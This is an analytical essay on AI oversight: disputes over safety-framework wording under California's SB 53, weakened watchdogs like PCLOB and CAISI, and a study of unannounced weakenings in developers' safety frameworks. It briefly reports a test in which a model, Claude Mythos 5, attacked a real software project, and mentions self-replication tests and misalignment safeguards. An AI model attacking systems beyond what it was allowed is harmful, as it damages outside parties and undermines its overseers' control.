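Some of this pressure goes away if a company settles the meaning of a term before a model's release depends on it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came out two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers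 can become twice as productive and still have to wait for computing power. But Anthropic published both readings along with its choice, and did not have to defend that choice during a release.

### Alleged breaches under SB 53

Before SB 53 took effect, a developer that misread its own framework risked little more than criticism. Now a disagreement over a framework's wording can become a legal dispute.

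The first prominent case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. In the Midas Project's view, that rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

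According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant these safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz each examined the text and concluded that it was not ambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI should have added the safeguards or delayed the release.

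Even if the text allows OpenAI's reading, that reading makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. The duty may therefore never take effect.

The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, for at most $1 million per violation. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. An unclear sentence makes that exemption easier to claim. The exemption does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a court might still have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant.

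The Federal Reserve stretched section 20 a long way, but it took public comments, printed its chairman's dissent, and defended its reading before judges who could have rejected it. OpenAI announced its reading in the safety report for a model it was releasing, and no outside body had to approve the reading first.

A developer can also narrow its legal duty by choosing which document the law applies to. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. If so, Anthropic could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law. A company might reasonably keep its most ambitious promises out of a document that a prosecutor can enforce, since it would otherwise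 make fewer of them. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 on the grounds that developers would have to spell out how they assess and reduce risk, and by Gallagher's account its compliance framework does this less clearly than the Responsible Scaling Policy.

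## Overseers that stay in place with less capacity or a new task

Drift and conversion can affect the overseer as well as the rule. In drift, the overseer keeps its name and legal powers but loses the staff, money, information or votes it needs to use those powers. In conversion, it keeps its staff, but its superiors direct them to another purpose. More money would help an overseer that is short of staff, but one with a new purpose would probably spend it on that purpose.

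### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023 and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

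The required audit is mostly one calculation. The auditor finds what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied the published audits while building software to automate them. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists demographic coverage and data reliability among the areas that need attention.

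The department's bigger problem is finding out which employers have to do an audit. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV can reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

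Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tried to measure compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18, or about 5%, had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, which outsiders don't know. The table shows what the 18 audits would mean under three invented assumptions, if all 18 employers were covered.

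| Share of the 391 using a covered tool | Employers that owed an audit | Share of those that posted one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |

A missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law, so missing audits are consistent with both near-perfect compliance and almost none. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply and leave the audit unpublished.

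In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. Auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

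These were only possible breaches, and some employers may have had a good defence. But the gap between one and 17 is too large to blame on secretive employers alone. State auditors found far more when they looked at the companies themselves, so the department probably could have found more.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better complaint handling and more proactive checks should catch employers that visibly fall short, but they will do less about an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply and says nothing. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool would help, because the city could investigate and penalise a false declaration, whereas it now has no statement from these employers to check.

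Local Law 144 is an imperfect example of drift, because the city had never enforced it vigorously and employers had this discretion from the first day. In that respect the law is closer to a rule that never governed the work, although the department had powers it failed to use.

### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency with five seats, reviews how American counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reported. One Republican seat was already empty, which left Beth Williams as the only member.

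LeBlanc told Hendrix in an interview in *Watching the Watchers* that the board's statute requires at least three members to conduct business. Its remaining staff could still work, but the board could no longer adopt findings or recommendations in its own name. The board confirmed in its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it still lacked a quorum that September, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026.

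The board would normally have advised Congress on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due for renewal in 2026. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The board also matters to the agreement that lets companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. European confidence in American safeguards relied substantially on the board's independent reporting, according to the introduction to LeBlanc's interview on Just Security.

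The agency published a report on Section 702 anyway in April 2026, which supported the surveillance powers. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the board was still producing "professional staff reports" under rules it had adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the removals illegal and told Americans not to be fooled by the report.

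The defence has some merit, since the full board had approved the procedure in advance and staff can do careful work without a vote. But the full board split three to two when it reported on Section 702 in 2023. The majority, which did not include Williams, wanted agencies to get a court's approval before searching the collected material for Americans' communications. Trump then removed all three members of that majority, so even if Williams is right about surveillance, the board no longer has anyone who disagrees with her.

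A reader could easily miss the difference, because the agency's *Events and Press* page lists the document as the "PCLOB 2026 FISA Section 702 Report". The page also records Williams's speech at a privacy symposium in Venice and a meeting with a European commissioner about the board's "continuing role" in data transfers. If the board had been empty, it would have been obvious that it couldn't review anything.

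### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute is a better case for studying conversion because its purpose changed in writing. It began in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) explains that the institute supported duties that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had given the Commerce Department. The institute survived the order's revocation in January 2025.

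On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the institute's mission, as described in ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) and Nextgov's article, with CAISI's mission in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

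| | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance American AI innovation while keeping systems secure |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights, among others | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign systems | Not among its three goals | Compare American and adversary systems, and look for hidden backdoors |
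| Work with others | Support institutions that coordinate on AI safety | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of AI standards |

The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but Lutnick said that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long and that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards".

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (statement in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition.

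Carvao is right about the mission statement. It no longer mentions individual rights, and it gives the centre a new duty to argue against foreign regulation of the companies whose models it tests. MacKenzie's view fits the testing better. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological and cyber abilities. CAISI kept testing for those dangers and added public reports on Chinese models, including one on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's.

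CAISI's access to American models also grew. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that the centre had also renegotiated the old institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from across government give feedback through a taskforce the old institute set up in November 2024.

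If the story had ended in May 2026, the centre would have been a fairly good advertisement for a narrower mission.

### Testing moves out of public view

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before their wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) stresses that the order requires no licence or preclearance. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) thought it might offer only performative reassurance and change little about when and how companies release models.

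The order gave the central tasks to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to run a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would also help attackers. In a letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd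 supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The centre also lost two directors. The first was hired and fired within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

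By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In early November the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Critics in the story feared that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer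 to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

By late 2026 the government was again seeking information about powerful models before their release, so the reporting duty in Biden's order has partly come back. The new version is voluntary, but it includes testing, which can reveal more than a company's own report. The centre may have more influence over releases than the old institute did, especially if developers take a request from the White House more seriously than one from NIST, but it may also have less. Unless the centre publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether they lead companies to fix their models or are ignored.

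That summer, the Pentagon similarly stopped publishing reports on weapons tests and made cuts to its independent testing office, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Without the reports, the public will have a harder time judging who was right.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

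Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

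The British institute's work changed much less than its name, even though the renaming sounds like the American change. In May 2024, well before the renaming, its first set of published results on leading models already covered mostly security subjects: chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. In April 2025, after the renaming, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December even covered people's use of chatbots for emotional support, a subject far from national security.

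In October 2026 the institute published its investigation of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The report embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, which had run the test with internet access on. Its publication is some evidence that the institute had not become a promoter of the industry, because a promoter would have had good reason to withhold it.

The change is still a loss for anyone who wanted the institute to study bias. The government could reasonably answer that Britain already had equality and data protection regulators with legal powers over discrimination, while the institute could only do research.

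The general case for narrower missions is good. A small team can become expert in a few dangers, and security work gives it grounds to request classified intelligence that a general safety body might not get. In the United States, the narrower mission may also have saved the institute, since the new administration disliked much of what it associated with "AI safety". CAISI's 40 evaluations and three new agreements support this argument, as does the British institute's output.

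CAISI, the American centre, published for about a year under its narrower mission and stopped in June 2026 when officials told it to, so its silence since then is not good evidence against the narrower mission. The danger seems to come from political control over publication, which existed under both missions. Britain's institute is also part of a government department, so its continued openness depends partly on ministers.

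The Federation of American Scientists says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims for AI systems still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose. This overlooks the British institute's published tests and CAISI's unpublished ones. But Americans who want a recent assessment from their own government still have to rely largely on the companies and the assessors they choose.

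### The capacity ratio

Changes of name attract attention, but an overseer can weaken without any such event if its work grows faster than its resources. A simple way to detect this is to divide resources by workload:

C = R / W

R is the overseer's staff or annual budget, and W is the number of models or firms it oversees. The American centre receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News. Congress capped the institute's funding at the same amount in the 2024 fiscal year. The overseer had agreements with two developers in August 2024 and five in May 2026.

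| | Annual budget (R) | Developers with agreements (W) | Budget per developer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $10 million | 2 | $5 million |
| May 2026 | $10 million | 5 | $2 million |

The centre's budget per developer fell by 60%, although nobody cut the total. The new agreements were still an improvement because they brought three more developers into testing, but each developer can now expect less of the centre's attention. The British institute has a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times as large. If it covered the same five developers, it would have about $16 million for each.

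The ratio can also be budget per evaluation. If the centre did all 40 evaluations in the twenty months after August 2024 and spent its whole budget on them, each cost about $420,000. The true figure must be lower, since the centre also helps to write standards and represents the United States abroad. Companies sometimes spend far more on training a model, though good tests don't necessarily get more expensive as fast as training does.

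CISA, which the June order gave a part in testing, lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Even if its acting director hires the 300 people he planned to, the agency will have a little under four-fifths of its former staff. It would have fewer people for each task even if its workload stayed the same, and the testing adds to that workload.

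The trend in an overseer's budget per developer is more useful than its level, because nobody knows how much is enough. Staff numbers are usually better than budgets for comparing countries with different salaries. Better tools can also let the same staff do more, so a centre that automates its tests might examine five developers in 2026 as thoroughly as it examined two in 2024.

Some failures don't show up in the ratio. With only one of its five members, the privacy board can't act as a board, so R should count as zero rather than 20% for any duty that needs a vote. For New York's hiring law, R is known because the department's budget is public, but W is hard to measure. It is the number of employers using covered tools, and employers decide for themselves whether they are using one.

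Conversion requires a further correction, because a well-funded overseer may be spending its money on something else. The corrected ratio is C = sR / W, where s is the share of the overseer's resources that still goes to its original task. If an agency oversees five firms and its budget rises from $10 million to $15 million while s falls from 90% to 40%, R / W rises from $2 million to $3 million per firm, but C falls from $1.8 million to $1.2 million. For the American centre, an outsider would have to estimate s from what it publishes, and it has published no evaluations since the pause.

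## Revisions to safety frameworks that developers do not announce

A developer can also weaken a safeguard by editing the text that promises it. Few people compare a new version of a safety framework with the old one line by line. Most read the developer's account of the revision, usually a blog post or a changelog, and miss any changes it leaves out. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu tries to measure these omissions with the silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a framework that the developer's account does not identify.

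### How the measure works

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve published frameworks, 43 files in all, along with each developer's account of each revision. Nine of the files are replacements that a developer uploaded under an existing version label. Eight of them made only minor changes, such as to a link or a misspelt surname. In the ninth, in March 2025, Meta kept the label 1.1 but deleted the words "match or" from the passage defining which models its framework covered, so models that only equalled the best existing ones no longer counted.

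Seven of the developers have revised their frameworks a total of nineteen times. For twelve of those revisions, Zhu matched each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one, then looked for new commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 commitment instances. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely, including statements about what it may do as well as what it must do.

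A change is material if it alters one of the six dimensions Zhu distinguishes, such as a commitment's trigger or its consequence. The strength of an obligation has four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must" or "will", "intend" or "aim", "may" or "consider", and "recommend". Weakening an obligation by a level is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. If a developer promises tests "including" three named kinds, removing one of them is material, but removing an item listed after "for example" is not, because the item is only an illustration.

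For each material change, Zhu asks what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. The change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the general class it belongs to, without making clear what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't identify it even that loosely. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, there are two versions of the rate:

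Strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

Lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

The strict version treats a vague mention as no announcement, and the lenient version treats it as good enough.

### Anthropic's version 3.0, worked by hand

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, made more material changes than any other revision in the study. Zhu counts 86, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31% (27 of 86).

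Anthropic explained the revision at length in a blog post, including its reasons for restructuring the policy, but organised the post by theme and did not list the changes. One unannounced change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need more than baseline safeguards but had no clear threshold yet. Anthropic only partly announced another change, to the rules on when it must fully assess a model. Version 2.2 required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced in the post that Risk Reports would appear every three to six months but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger.

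Zhu's standard for an announcement is fairly generous. Version 2.2 also contained a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances, which Anthropic dropped. Zhu counts this as announced because Anthropic told readers that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", though hardly anyone would guess from that phrase that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

### Results across developers

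Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were xAI's and had no such account, so they have no rate of silent changes. In the eight, 252 of 392 material changes were silent under the strict reading, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). Under the lenient reading, 118 were silent, or 30% (26% to 35%). Only the strict reading counts as silent the 34% of changes that developers mentioned too vaguely for a reader to tell what had happened. The table shows the rates Zhu reports for each revision.

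| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate (95% interval) | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% (45–66%) | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% (57–76%) | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% (42–71%) | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% (58–87%) | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% (31–66%) | 11% |
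| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% (56–76%) | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% (65–95%) | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% (51–85%) | 25% |

Longer accounts did not make the changes much clearer. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and still left two-thirds of the changes unclear. The strict rate was 61% for itemised changelogs and 70% for narrative accounts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu also finds that the rate falls as the number of separate items in an account rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58. But eight revisions are too few to establish a correlation of that size, and it shrinks to −0.13 after dividing the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

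Across all twelve revisions, developers loosened most of the existing commitments that they materially changed, weakening, removing or relocating 230 of 306, or 75% (70% to 80%). For instance, OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases. In version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI replaced this promise with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

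The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added in the same revisions. If we include them, 230 of 479 changes (48%) loosened something. Some of the additions are probably weak, but a developer that drops ten promises and makes twelve new ones has not necessarily lowered its standards. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it tightens a commitment in one way and loosens it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

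Developers did not announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) under the strict reading, which counts a vague mention as unannounced. Under the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures are 33% and 30%. Most of the gap under the strict reading comes from vague mentions, which were all that developers gave 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

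Google DeepMind accounts for much of the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. In its two revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent under the strict reading, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. Among the other developers, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent under the same reading.

Some developers do announce plainly that they have weakened a framework. When Meta changed what it would do with a model at its "high" risk threshold, it recorded the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its changelog, where it was easy to find.

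### Four ways to loosen a sentence

Three of the patterns below come from Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision. The earlier wording is in version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the later wording is in version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The last pattern comes from Anthropic's version 3.0, and Zhu quotes both texts.

| Pattern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" becomes "may" | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
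| A number disappears | AI progress accelerates substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress accelerates substantially "from historical rates" |
| Named councils become an unnamed function | Bodies "such as" three named councils approve the response to a dangerous model | An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the safety case is adequate |
| A commitment moves to another document | Anthropic plans security audits, including "independent testing with expert red-teamers" | A separate document describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |

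A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are low enough. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework required the company to keep updating the safety case after release, whereas version 3.0 lets the company decide whether an update is necessary. Version 3.0 slightly offsets this change by sending any material update to the governance function for review.

The missing number matters less than it seems to, because "e.g." marked the doubling as only an example. The missing baseline years matter more, because without them it is harder to tell what rate of progress counts as an acceleration. A bigger change comes at the start of the same sentence. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model with the ability no longer reaches the threshold until someone uses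 it that way. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. That may well have been the aim, but the description did not disclose that this threshold had become harder to reach.

xAI went further in June 2026, when it replaced its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test with a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable.

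The councils were also named only as examples, after "such as". But version 2.0 separately assigned the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company carried out the framework, and version 3.0 names no council. Google DeepMind added a short governance section in version 3.1, in April 2026. A commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), points out that this section does not identify who can block a deployment. The commentary still calls version 3.1 a "meaningful improvement" because it adds earlier warning levels and better protection against insiders. Zhu's figures also suggest that version 3.1 was better than most revisions. It has the lowest strict rate of the eight, and only 6 of its 16 changes to existing commitments weakened them.

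In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year. In version 3.1, it promises only a yearly review, and none of the changelog's six items for that version mentions the change.

### Companion documents

Anthropic now describes its security testing in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. Zhu calls this a companion document, a policy that a developer publishes alongside its main framework. Anthropic presented much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It also said in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would address some regulatory requirements in separate documents. But it did not connect this to the audits it had removed from the policy, so a reader of the announcement would not know to look for them elsewhere.

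Moving a commitment into the compliance document can strengthen it, because the new promise may be legally enforceable when the old one wasn't. In this case, though, the wording also became much less specific, and a vague duty is hard to enforce. Anthropic's security audits may be as thorough as before, but its commitment now describes them in less detail.

Developers also revise companion documents. The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu could obtain only the latest because Anthropic had withdrawn the other three from the website that hosts it. Readers can see what changes Anthropic reports but cannot check them. OpenAI now has a separate compliance framework too. The GovAI commentary regards such separation as unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single document.

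### Reliability of the figures

Zhu, the only human coder, wrote the rules for coding the changes, made the first decisions with help from a Claude model, and settled the disputed cases. Claude models then repeated the coding several times, and two different Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely on whether a change was material and what kind it was, but much less on whether a developer had announced it. On that question, the two new models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

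Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The overall strict rate still seems fairly reliable, since the two models' own rates on the sample were within about six points of Zhu's. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less reliable because it depends on this distinction. The significance test for the gap (p = 0.022) also treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an account and probably the people who wrote it. Elsewhere in the study, Zhu gives the same warning about a similar test.

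The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. Counting a whole section as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Models from one family may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also one of the companies in the study. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic's two strict rates fall on either side of the average. Zhu has published the coding sheets and instructions, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders.

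Nobody knows whether 64% is unusual. Zhu did not apply the measure to other regulated documents, such as privacy policies or banks' risk policies, and companies may describe revisions to those documents just as badly. The rate also measures only what a reader can see, so a high rate doesn't show that a developer meant to hide anything.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, a concept from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. People in a large organisation specialise, so in the ordinary course of work no one group sees all of the organisation's departures from its own rules. Similarly, the people who revised a framework may write the changelog theme by theme, as they understood the revision, without noticing every sentence that changed under each theme. This explanation fits the large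 number of partially announced changes well.

It doesn't explain why changes that weaken a framework would escape notice more often than changes that strengthen it. Zhu thinks decoupling does, because an organisation that displays a formal structure to outsiders has reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, and says the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

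That enthusiasm could also make structural secrecy a plausible explanation again. A team that spends months designing a new kind of report, and deletes a few old promises to make room for it, will naturally write about the report. The weakenings would then get less attention because of how the company divided the work, even if nobody was thinking about appearances. Distinguishing the two explanations would require drafts or internal messages, which might show whether the people who wrote the account knew what had been lost.

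The evidence for decoupling is therefore rather weak. The directional gap comes largely from one company and depends on a distinction that coders find hard to make. Decoupling also concerns what an organisation does, and Zhu studied only documents. A developer could describe its revisions badly and follow its framework closely, or the reverse.

### Duties to explain a revision

California's SB 53 requires developers to justify revisions to their safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice has more detailed requirements. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the update within five business days.

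A developer can meet either duty with a general description. It might explain that it has made its safeguards less prescriptive so that it can adapt them. That is a reason, and even a fair summary, but it leaves readers to work out which safeguards the developer means. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of improvement.

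A legal minimum can also give a developer an easy reason to do less. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, the same interval as in the EU Code. In its changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the interval had doubled.

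Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A developer could meet this requirement with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. Zhu tested the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. The two short summaries Anthropic published with it left two of those changes unclear.

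The proposal would take developers little work, since they know what they changed and already have both texts. Anthropic has promised something similar in version 3.4 of its policy, which commits it to record the differences from the previous text in the changelog. The entry for that version lists five changes and explains most of them. But the practice is voluntary, so a developer can omit it even for a major revision. Version 3.0 changed more commitments than any other revision, yet its changelog entry consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement, and Anthropic published no redline.

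A legal duty would also reduce the damage when a company's accounts of the same revision differ. The changelog inside Anthropic's policy records that version 2.1 dropped the deadline for defining each safety level's tests. The summary of that version on Anthropic's web page mentions "minor updates" and a new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds, but not the dropped deadline.

Zhu's proposed duty would still have weaknesses. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so the developer would probably decide which changes to list. Anthropic called its change to the insider-threat footnote minor, but some outsiders would have put it at the top of the list. It can also be hard to tell whether a change makes a framework stricter or looser. The redline for version 3.1 did not show this for two of the five changes, and even the developer may be unsure whether a clearer definition is stricter.

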